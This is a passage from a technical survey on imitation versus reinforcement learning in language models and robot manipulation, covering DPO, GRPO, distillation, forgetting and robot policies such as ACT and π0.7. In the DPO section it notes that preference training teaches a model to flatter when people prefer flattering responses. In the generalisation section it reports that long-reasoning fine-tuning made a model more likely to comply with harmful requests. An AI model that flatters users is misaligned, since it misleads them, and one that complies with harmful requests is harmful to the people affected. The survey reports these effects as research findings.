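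Under the working rule, the basic Cosmos Policy counts as imitation. The planning version is closer to AlphaZero because it chooses among proposed actions using a value estimate learned from the results of trials, many of them its own. The policy that proposes those actions is still learned from demonstrations.

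## Language models trained with and without reinforcement learning, 2018 to 2026

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, so its dynamics are known exactly. If x is the prompt and y is a response with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the policy gives the response the probability

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both train a language model without a reward. Pretraining adjusts the network to give a high probability to each next token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. This is behaviour cloning, with the writers as the experts. SFT continues with the same loss, −log π(y|x), on a smaller set of prompts and good responses.

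### What imitation achieved

Language models improved a great deal through imitation alone. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-4 (2023) came from increasing pretraining a millionfold. By 2022, pretrained models could attempt many tasks from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on varied instructions also improved their responses to instructions that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

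Researchers trace several faults of these models to imitation. A model that predicts human text well also reproduces human errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. The model should know about it, but shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers. A coding assistant should recognise common bugs but write code like the best programmers in its data, who may be rare. Cloning alone doesn't teach a model to distinguish what it should know from what it should write. A model also continues from its own mistakes, so errors can compound, as they do in a driving policy trained by cloning.

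SFT on excellent responses reduces these faults, but people have to write those responses, and choosing the better of two is often easier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make many such choices, a reward model learns to predict them, and an RL algorithm trains the language model to score well with the reward model. This requires several large networks and constant sampling from the language model, and training is often unstable, so researchers looked for ways to avoid the RL stage.

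### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF usually maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over the policy's own responses, r is the learned reward and π_ref is the model before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a supervised loss has the same solution. The derivation takes four steps:

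1. Find the best policy for a given reward. It is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π = π*.
2. Rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Put this into the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, in which people prefer response y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses and cancels.
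4. Replace π* with the network in training, π_θ, and maximise the probability of the choices people made. The loss for each pair is −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Suppose π_ref gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the other response 0.4, while the network now gives both 0.3. The ratios of the network's probabilities to π_ref's are 1.5 and 0.75, so with β = 1 the network's implied chance that a person prefers the first response is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.75) = 2/3. Training raises this chance by making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The size of each update is proportional to the remaining error, here 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

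In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the RL algorithm PPO and did at least as well at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO and RL have the same solution only if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the comparisons cover the responses the model might give. Unlike RL, DPO does not try out new responses during training. DPO replaces RL's training procedure but keeps its goal, so either method will train the model to flatter if people consistently prefer flattering responses.

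### Training on a model's own successes

A model can also generate its own demonstrations. In rejection sampling, it writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check selects the good ones, and SFT trains the model on those. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth version of its chat model, then added PPO after it. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller models trained on them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) says that STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, three methods for improving a model with its own outputs, follow the same pattern.

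Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a model's own correct responses is very close to a policy gradient. REINFORCE without a baseline averages r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) over the model's own responses. If r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, this average equals the SFT gradient on the correct responses multiplied by the model's success rate on that prompt. With fresh samples for every update, the two methods differ only in how much weight each prompt gets. If SFT uses one correct response per prompt, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts as much as one it solves 99% of the time.

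Rejection sampling usually takes many training steps on one batch of samples, while RL collects new samples as the policy changes. Rejection sampling still counts as RL under the working rule, because the filter acts as a reward for the model's own trials. Training on another model's filtered responses is imitation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes RL as a way to generate data, where the model learns to predict its own correct attempts. The essay adds that the model must already have some chance of finding a correct solution.

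### Distillation on the student's own outputs

In ordinary distillation, a student model trains by SFT on a stronger teacher's responses, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation corrects this as DAgger does. The student writes a response, the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every point in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher), summed over the tokens. To save computation, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities only for the student's 16 most likely tokens at each point.

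The order of the two models in the KL divergence affects what the student learns. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student) penalises the student for assigning low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher, so a small student may spread its probability too widely. The reverse, KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher), penalises tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, which lets the student concentrate its probability on one good way to answer.

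*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that the on-policy distillation update has the form of a REINFORCE policy gradient. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the log-ratio log(π_teacher/π_student) as a reward for each token. If the student picks a token to which it gave a probability of 50%, the reward is log 0.1 = −2.3 when the teacher gives that token 5%, and log 1.6 = 0.47 when the teacher gives it 80%. Because each token has its own reward, a long response provides thousands of training signals instead of one.

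Although the update is similar, this method is closer to DAgger than to RL because it compares each token with the teacher's probabilities at that point and ignores the quality of the finished response. It also depends on the teacher providing useful guidance on text it would not have generated, and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that this guidance becomes less reliable as the student's response continues. Some developers use several teachers, each specialized in one field, and send each prompt to the appropriate one.

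### The return of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning became central again in training models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites checkable rewards as one reason. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run code against tests, so training needs neither human preferences nor worked solutions.

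GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response the weight (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where r is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are calculated within the group. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 2 of 8 responses are correct, the correct ones get a weight of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) analyses SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and GRPO in a single framework. Each method changes the log-probability of some responses, and the methods differ in where the responses come from and how much weight they get.

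| Method | Who writes the responses | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | 1 for every response |
| Rejection sampling | The model at the start of the round | 1 if good, 0 otherwise |
| DPO | Usually the model before this stage | Positive for the preferred response, negative for the other |
| GRPO | The current model or a very recent version | Positive if better than the group's average, negative if worse |

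Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that reinforcement learning needs a task that agents can repeat many times in parallel, as well as a checkable reward. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but a shopping website will block a thousand agents that practise its checkout. Developers have to build copies of such sites, which takes a lot of labour.

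RL's share of training compute at the leading labs has clearly risen since 2024, but there is no reliable public figure for it in 2026. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that labs generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, described the labs as intensely focused on scaling up RL. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the company Cursor disclosed using more compute for RL on its coding model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. The article says the same of frontier labs in general, but one company's coding model is weak evidence for that. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that the data supplier Scale AI now works mostly on RL, which indicates demand for training tasks, not how labs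 divide their compute. Epoch AI calls the public data on RL scaling thin.

### Memorising and generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two kinds of fine-tuning. It used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the rule. The table gives success rates for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation, all under the new rules.

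| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. However, RL's gains on the card game were small, and the RL runs started from a model already trained with some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary for a stable output format.

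Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and traced it to models ignoring instructions that had never varied in training. They trained models by SFT on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and tested them with prompts that called for numbers instead. Success fell to nearly zero. They then built a fake version whose prompt called for numbers but whose scoring accepted only the old words. The models did about as well on it as on the original puzzle, which showed that they could still solve the puzzle but were answering with the old commands.

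Replacing the four commands with random words in each training example fixed this. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped the models handle larger boards and extra boxes. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL. But the reasoning came from a Qwen model that the researchers had first trained on each task with RL.

Short training can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but gained little in other subjects, and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, its score on a coding benchmark had risen from 37.5% before training to 55.1%, and its score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%. Training on a different mathematics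 dataset with poorer solutions cut the coding score to 20.4%. The long-reasoning data also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Comparisons of RL and SFT often match the number of problems, but RL may train on eight responses to each problem and SFT on only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the two with equal amounts of data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct response per problem scored lower. SFT on about 39,000 correct responses, as many as RL had produced, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers closed it, possibly because many of them contain correct intermediate steps.

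Supervised fine-tuning did better than RL when 90% of its training responses came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model. The result weakens the claim that supervised learning inherently memorises. It doesn't show that developers can do without RL, because an RL-trained model generated most of that data.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning (RL) helps weak base models but can harm strong ones. It also reports that some apparent improvements over plain SFT followed by RL came from bugs in the training software. After the bugs were fixed, plain SFT followed by RL did best.

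### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage a model's earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO, then compared models that had reached the same performance on the new task. The RL models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs.

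The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's responses to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where the researchers could train many networks to completion. RL usually moves a model less because it reinforces responses the model already gives, whereas SFT can pull it towards someone else's way of answering.

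Shenfeld and colleagues also tested two intermediate methods to find out which feature of RL matters. Training on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that used responses from other models and did penalise wrong ones, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL, and in the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting. The choice of training responses is therefore the main protection for earlier abilities. The experiments used fairly small models, so the relationship may differ at the largest scale.

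### New abilities or better odds

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

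In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each model had 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 hard problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Unlike RL, distillation from a stronger teacher expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

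Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that better reliability can amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising each step to 70% gives 17%. They used GRPO to train models on single operations in made-up algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models became able to solve some problems they had never solved in 128 attempts, and their success rates on single steps largely predicted which ones, but some other skills got worse.

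Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so whether RL has created an ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. Moving from one success in 400 attempts to one in six is a large practical change whether or not RL created the ability.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL only strengthens a base model's existing preferences. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. If RL only strengthened existing preferences, sampling more heavily from the responses the base model already favours should give a similar gain. This sampling helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, which suggests that RL did more than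 strengthen those preferences.

The researchers then let the base model write and substituted the RL model's top choice of token only where the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of RL's gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Using the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, reached only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from a few choices that the base model wouldn't have made. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model alone solved 61.4%. These results show that most of RL's accuracy gain doesn't require the loss of variety that usually comes with it, although the combination has to run both models for every token.

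## Robots trained on demonstrations at scale, 2022 to 2026

Engineers usually train walking policies by RL in a simulator, where falls do no damage and most of the physics involves the robot's own body. Object manipulation involves cloth, liquids and contacts that are hard to simulate, so most large manipulation policies since 2022 have started with behaviour cloning. Cloning became much better at these tasks in 2023, when researchers began training policies to predict whole sequences of actions and to generate those sequences by removing noise.

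### Predicting chunks of actions

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed robot built for under $20,000. To demonstrate a task, a person moves two small arms by hand, and two larger arms copy the motion while four cameras record. The robot receives a new command 50 times a second, so a ten-second task takes 500 commands, and an error of a few millimetres can ruin it. The researchers wanted to limit compounding errors without DAgger, because labelling corrections through this interface is slow and unnatural.

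Their policy, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), predicts the next k actions at once. In its basic form, it executes all of them before taking a new observation. With k = 100, the 500 decisions become 5. If each decision had a 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of a run without mistakes would rise from 0.7% to 95%. The real gain is smaller, since a hundred actions are harder to predict than one and the robot can't react to unexpected events in the middle of a chunk.

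Chunks also help with pauses in the demonstrations. A policy that chooses one action at a time from the current image may get stuck in a pause, because the image stays the same and most of the actions recorded with it are to keep still. A chunk longer than the pause includes the movement that follows.

To react sooner and avoid jerks where chunks meet, ACT can predict a new chunk at every step. Several chunks then include an action for the current step, and the robot executes the weighted average of those actions. The weights are exp(−mi), where i = 0 for the oldest prediction, so a smaller m gives more weight to predictions from newer observations.

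Training minimises

‖Â − A‖² + β KL(q(z|A, x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where A is the demonstrated chunk, Â is the predicted one, and x here is the position of the joints. A second network, q, compresses the demonstrated chunk into a short code z, which tells the policy which style of movement to reproduce. The KL term limits how much information z can carry. When the robot runs on its own there is no demonstration to compress, so ACT sets z to zero and always predicts the same chunk from the same observation.

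Trained on 50 demonstrations, or about ten minutes of recordings, ACT succeeded 80–90% of the time on tasks such as opening a small condiment cup and slotting a battery into place.

### Generating actions by removing noise

Chunking doesn't solve the averaging problem that sends a cloned driver into a tree. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, avoided this by adapting the method behind many image generators. Training repeats three steps:

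1. Take a recorded sequence of actions A and the observation y that came before it.
2. Add random noise ε to A, at a randomly chosen noise level j.
3. Train a network to predict the noise, with the loss ‖ε − ε_θ(y, A + ε, j)‖².

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies

A ← α(A − γ ε_θ(y, A, j) + fresh noise),

lowering j each time until a clean sequence remains. A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the amount of fresh noise. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence and then generates a new one, much as an MPC controller re-plans. Ten rounds of noise removal took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

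The loss is still a squared error, so the network still predicts an average, but it is now the average noise given a particular noisy action. If −1 means passing the tree on the left, 1 means passing it on the right, and the demonstrations are evenly split, ordinary cloning predicts 0. With a noisy action of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 3, the original action could easily have been either −1 or 1, and its average is 0.03. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the original was probably 1, and its average is 0.83. Early rounds, when the noise is large, therefore barely favour either side, and later rounds push the action towards whichever side it is already on, so a noisy action of −0.3 would end up on the left.

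*MARS Policy* (2026) attributes this ability in flow matching, a closely related method, to the random starting point. Chi and colleagues credit both the starting point and the fresh noise in Diffusion Policy. In one of their tests, a robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go around it on either side. Diffusion Policy learned both routes and kept to one in each run, while two older methods favoured one side and a third failed to commit to either. Generating a whole sequence of actions also helps, because a robot that chose each step separately could alternate between left and right. Across 15 tasks, Diffusion Policy improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9%.

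Later work suggests that the method's ability to represent several valid actions may not be the main reason for that success, and that typical demonstration sets may seldom require it. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found across 28 benchmarks that the most important factor was the combination of adding noise in training and computing the action in several steps, each with its own training target. Neither requires the demonstrations to disagree. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) detected little disagreement in standard simulated datasets, and policies that predict a single answer remained competitive on them. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that even when a demonstrator does vary, trained diffusion policies often settle on one action per observation,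 partly because large networks nearly memorise datasets of this size.

### Vision-language-action models

ACT and Diffusion Policy usually learn one task from scratch. Google DeepMind instead built RT-2 (2023) by fine-tuning a large model that already connected images with text, using both robot demonstrations and web data. RT-2 divides each dimension of an action into 256 ranges and represents the action as a short string of tokens, so it can learn to copy demonstrations with the same next-token loss used to train language models. The robot can also use what the model learned about objects and words from the web.

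Tokens are a slow way to control a fast robot. Two arms with six joints and a gripper each need 14 numbers per action, so a chunk of 50 actions would take 700 tokens under RT-2's scheme. The company Physical Intelligence addressed this in π0 (2024) by attaching an "action expert", a smaller network that reads the internal activity of the vision-language model and generates the whole chunk by flow matching. If A is the demonstrated chunk, ε is random noise and τ is between 0 and 1, the network sees the mixture τA + (1 − τ)ε and learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

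‖v_θ(y, τA + (1 − τ)ε, τ) − (A − ε)‖².

Suppose the demonstrated action is 1, the noise is −0.5 and τ = 0.4. The mixture is 0.1 and the target rate is 1.5, so moving at that rate for the remaining 0.6 brings the mixture to 1. At run time the policy starts from noise at τ = 0 and follows the predicted direction, commonly in five steps of 0.2.

The later π models keep this design. π0.5 (2025) also predicts the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before it acts. π0.6 (2025) uses Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and an 860-million-parameter action expert. The vision-language part still learns to predict compressed action tokens. Gradients from the action expert do not update this part, because Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) consider the token loss more stable.

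Policies trained by cloning can still learn to ignore instructions, a familiar weakness. If the robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the policy can predict the action from the scene alone. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tub, the reverse of their training. π0.7 did much better than earlier π models, which struggled.

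### What more data buys

Language models could learn from text already on the web, but people have to record nearly all robot demonstrations. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a large attempt to collect demonstrations more cheaply. Researchers at Xiaomi assembled over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers with cameras, which people can use in homes, shops and factories without a robot. An existing vision-language model then took about two weeks to describe how the scene changed in each short segment. A second training stage used about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data to adapt the policy to real arms and ordinary instructions.

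To measure the effect of data scale, the researchers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on different shares of a 20,000-hour subset. They then gave each version the same second stage of training and tested it on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects.

| Hours of handheld-gripper data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

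The first 2,500 hours of data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and the last 10,000 raised it by 6. Success was still rising, but with diminishing returns, and the experiment doesn't show what the other 80,000 hours contributed. Larger models also did better. With 20,000 hours of data, the 2-, 5- and 10-billion-parameter versions succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time.

The full model also learned new tasks from little data. After fine-tuning on an average of less than ten hours of data per task, it succeeded in 75% of trials on four difficult tasks, such as refilling a printer, compared with 40% for π0.5. Each figure comes from only 40 trials. On RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, it averaged 57.4%, compared with 46.6% for the previous best model. On long tasks that combined skills in ways absent from the training data, it scored 32.1%, more than double the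 next-best score.

The variety of tasks in a robot's training data may matter more than the number of hours. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their data with the most diverse tasks, π0.7 did much worse on unfamiliar tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

For a single task, pretraining matters most when demonstrations are scarce. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The robot was an SO-101, an arm that costs a few hundred dollars. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, apart from image encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. SmolVLA (a small VLA) and π0.5 were pretrained on other robot data. At each data size, all four policies were trained on the same demonstrations and tested on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

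| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 40% |

Most of these percentages come from 40 trials, so differences of less than about 25 points could be chance. π0.5 had a clear advantage with 12 or 25 demonstrations and no measurable one with 100 or 200. Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed, so π0.5 trained on each image about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only twice with 200. The experiment therefore can't show that π0.5 had reached its limit. π0.5 was also tested in dimmer light than ACT.

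Small details of the data and training had effects as large as the choice of policy. Operators typically paused for 2.8 seconds before moving at the start of a demonstration. Diffusion Policy learned to copy the pause and never started moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the pause from the same recordings, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials, and the table shows this version. SmolVLA, trained with the pause, never moved in 47% of its trials. Diffusion Policy's action chunks covered 1.6 seconds, so the first chunk of most demonstrations contained no movement, whereas ACT's chunks covered 3.3 seconds and usually included the first movement. Chunk length can't be the full explanation, because π0.5 also used short chunks and always started.

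The choice of fine-tuning method for π0.5 mattered even more. Updating the whole action expert gave 130 successes in 200 trials on this arm. Updating only small add-on matrices, a common way to save memory, gave 4 in 110. A brief test with a higher learning rate suggested that better settings could have made the second method work.

### Blending recordings at run time

A policy can also imitate without compressing its demonstrations into a network. Behavior Predictive Control, which Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, stores the recordings and does the following at every step:

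1. Find recorded moments whose recent observations and actions resemble the robot's own.
2. Choose weights g that add up to 1 and make the blend of those histories match the current one. The weights minimise ½‖Hg − z‖² + λ‖g‖, where the columns of H are the recorded histories and z is the current one.
3. Apply the same weights to the actions that followed in the recordings.
4. Add a small correction.

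In the running example, suppose a person chose −0.7 at x = 1 and −0.2 at x = 0.5. If the robot is at x = 0.8, weighting those two positions by 0.6 and 0.4 reproduces its position, and applying the same weights to the actions gives −0.5, close to the optimal −0.494. Weights can be negative, so the method can also choose actions for positions slightly outside its data. At x = 1.2 the weights are 1.4 and −0.4, and the action is −0.9 instead of the optimal −0.74, because large weights of opposite sign magnify the person's errors.

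Adang and colleagues compared the retrieval method with a fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm, with 40 trials per task. The retrieval method succeeded 36 times at moving a bag of beans and 38 times at putting a sponge in a drawer, while π0.5 succeeded 39 and 40 times. The third task was to move a bag from one plate to the other. The retrieval method succeeded 34 times, while π0.5 succeeded 8 times. π0.5 receives only the current observation, so halfway through the move it had no information about which plate the bag had come from. The retrieval method also receives recent history, so this result is evidence for memory more than for retrieval.

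The new policy took between 30 seconds and two minutes to prepare, compared with 20 hours of fine-tuning for π0.5, and it can run 75 times a second on a small onboard computer. Engineers can trace each action to the recordings behind it and delete a bad recording without retraining a large network. The term "training-free" overstates the case, because the method fits both its measure of similarity and its correction to the data. Removing the correction cut its average success on eight simulated tasks from 73% to 42%. The full method's average was close to π0.5's 77%, but it did much worse on some tasks, including one involving a nut, where it succeeded 12% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 31% of the time. So far each policy handles only one task, and it needs more memory as recordings are added.

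### Reinforcement learning returns

Physical Intelligence added RL to its imitation-trained policies in late 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, began with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task and let it practise on real robots. Each round of practice has three steps:

1. Run the policy and record whether each attempt succeeded. On some attempts, a person takes over to correct mistakes.
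2. Train a second network to predict the value of each moment, which is minus the number of steps left until success, or a large negative number for an attempt that fails.
3. Label every action as better or worse than expected, and train the policy on all the data with this label as an extra input. The robot then runs with the label set to "positive".

Suppose the value network predicts 100 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The actions in between saved 20 steps, so they get a positive label if the threshold for the task is below 20. Human corrections always get a positive label.

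The last step is a form of outcome conditioning and uses supervised learning. But the whole loop is still RL under the working rule, because the results of the policy's own trials determine the labels and thus what the policy learns.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. One policy made espresso for 13 hours. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

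These results show that practice can remove specific faults that remain after training on demonstrations. Whether RL is the most efficient way to do this is untested, because none of the baselines received an equal amount of new human demonstrations. The choice of RL method also mattered, as PPO and another common method hardly improved on the starting policy when given the same robot data.

Each π∗0.6 specialist learned one type of task. In April 2026, Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7, a single model with no RL stage of its own, matched the specialists' success at espresso, laundry and box building, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. Its training data are labeled for speed, mistakes and quality (from 1 to 5). At run time, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. The model can also receive pictures of the next subgoal from a separate image generator.

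π0.7's training data include recordings from π∗0.6's RL training, which Ai and colleagues describe as distilling the specialists. The experiment therefore shows that supervised learning can combine skills discovered through RL into one general model, but not that the model could have reached the same level without RL.

Removing all recordings of robots acting on their own made π0.7 worse on all of these tasks, most of all in speed. That test doesn't isolate the contribution of RL either, because it also removed runs by policies without RL training, including failures that show unusual situations. The quality labels had a separate effect in a folding test, where adding lower-quality human demonstrations kept improving the model with labels but could harm the model without them.

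π0.7 also transferred skills to an unfamiliar robot. It folded T-shirts on a large two-armed machine for which the company had no folding data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, on their own first attempts with that machine, managed 80.6%. How far the model generalises to new tasks is harder to judge. With step-by-step spoken guidance it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which its developers presented as a new combination of skills. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that one of its training datasets shows a different robot arm opening an air fryer and placing a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much data, they can't say for certain which tasks are new. They report success rates of 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones.

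### Can imitation become reliable?

A 90% success rate is impressive in a demonstration but poor for regular work, because a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. To have a 90% chance of completing a hundred in a row, it needs to succeed 99.9% of the time.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), Vedder argued that imitation won't close this gap. Vedder, who is also listed as an author of π0.7, expects robots to follow the path of language models, which learned broadly by imitation and then became more dependable through RL. Imitation alone does little to teach a model which of its actions cause success, and the model can treat its own earlier mistakes as sound evidence. RL scores the final result, so a policy that can't recover from its mistakes scores badly. Vedder grants that people can correct a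 robot's errors with DAgger, but considers doing this for every new task unworkable. Vedder instead proposes rebuilding real scenes in a conventional simulator, training there with RL, and returning the policy to the real robot.

The case for more and better data is that imitation is still far from its limits. Success in the Xiaomi experiment was still rising at 20,000 hours of data, a fifth of the full dataset. ACT's success rate rose from 45% to 93% when demonstrations doubled from 50 to 100. Diffusion Policy hardly ever moved when trained on recordings that included a pause of a few seconds, but usually moved once the pause was cut. Many failures that look like limits of imitation may come from faults in the recordings. Demonstrations can also include recoveries from mistakes, which address drift directly.

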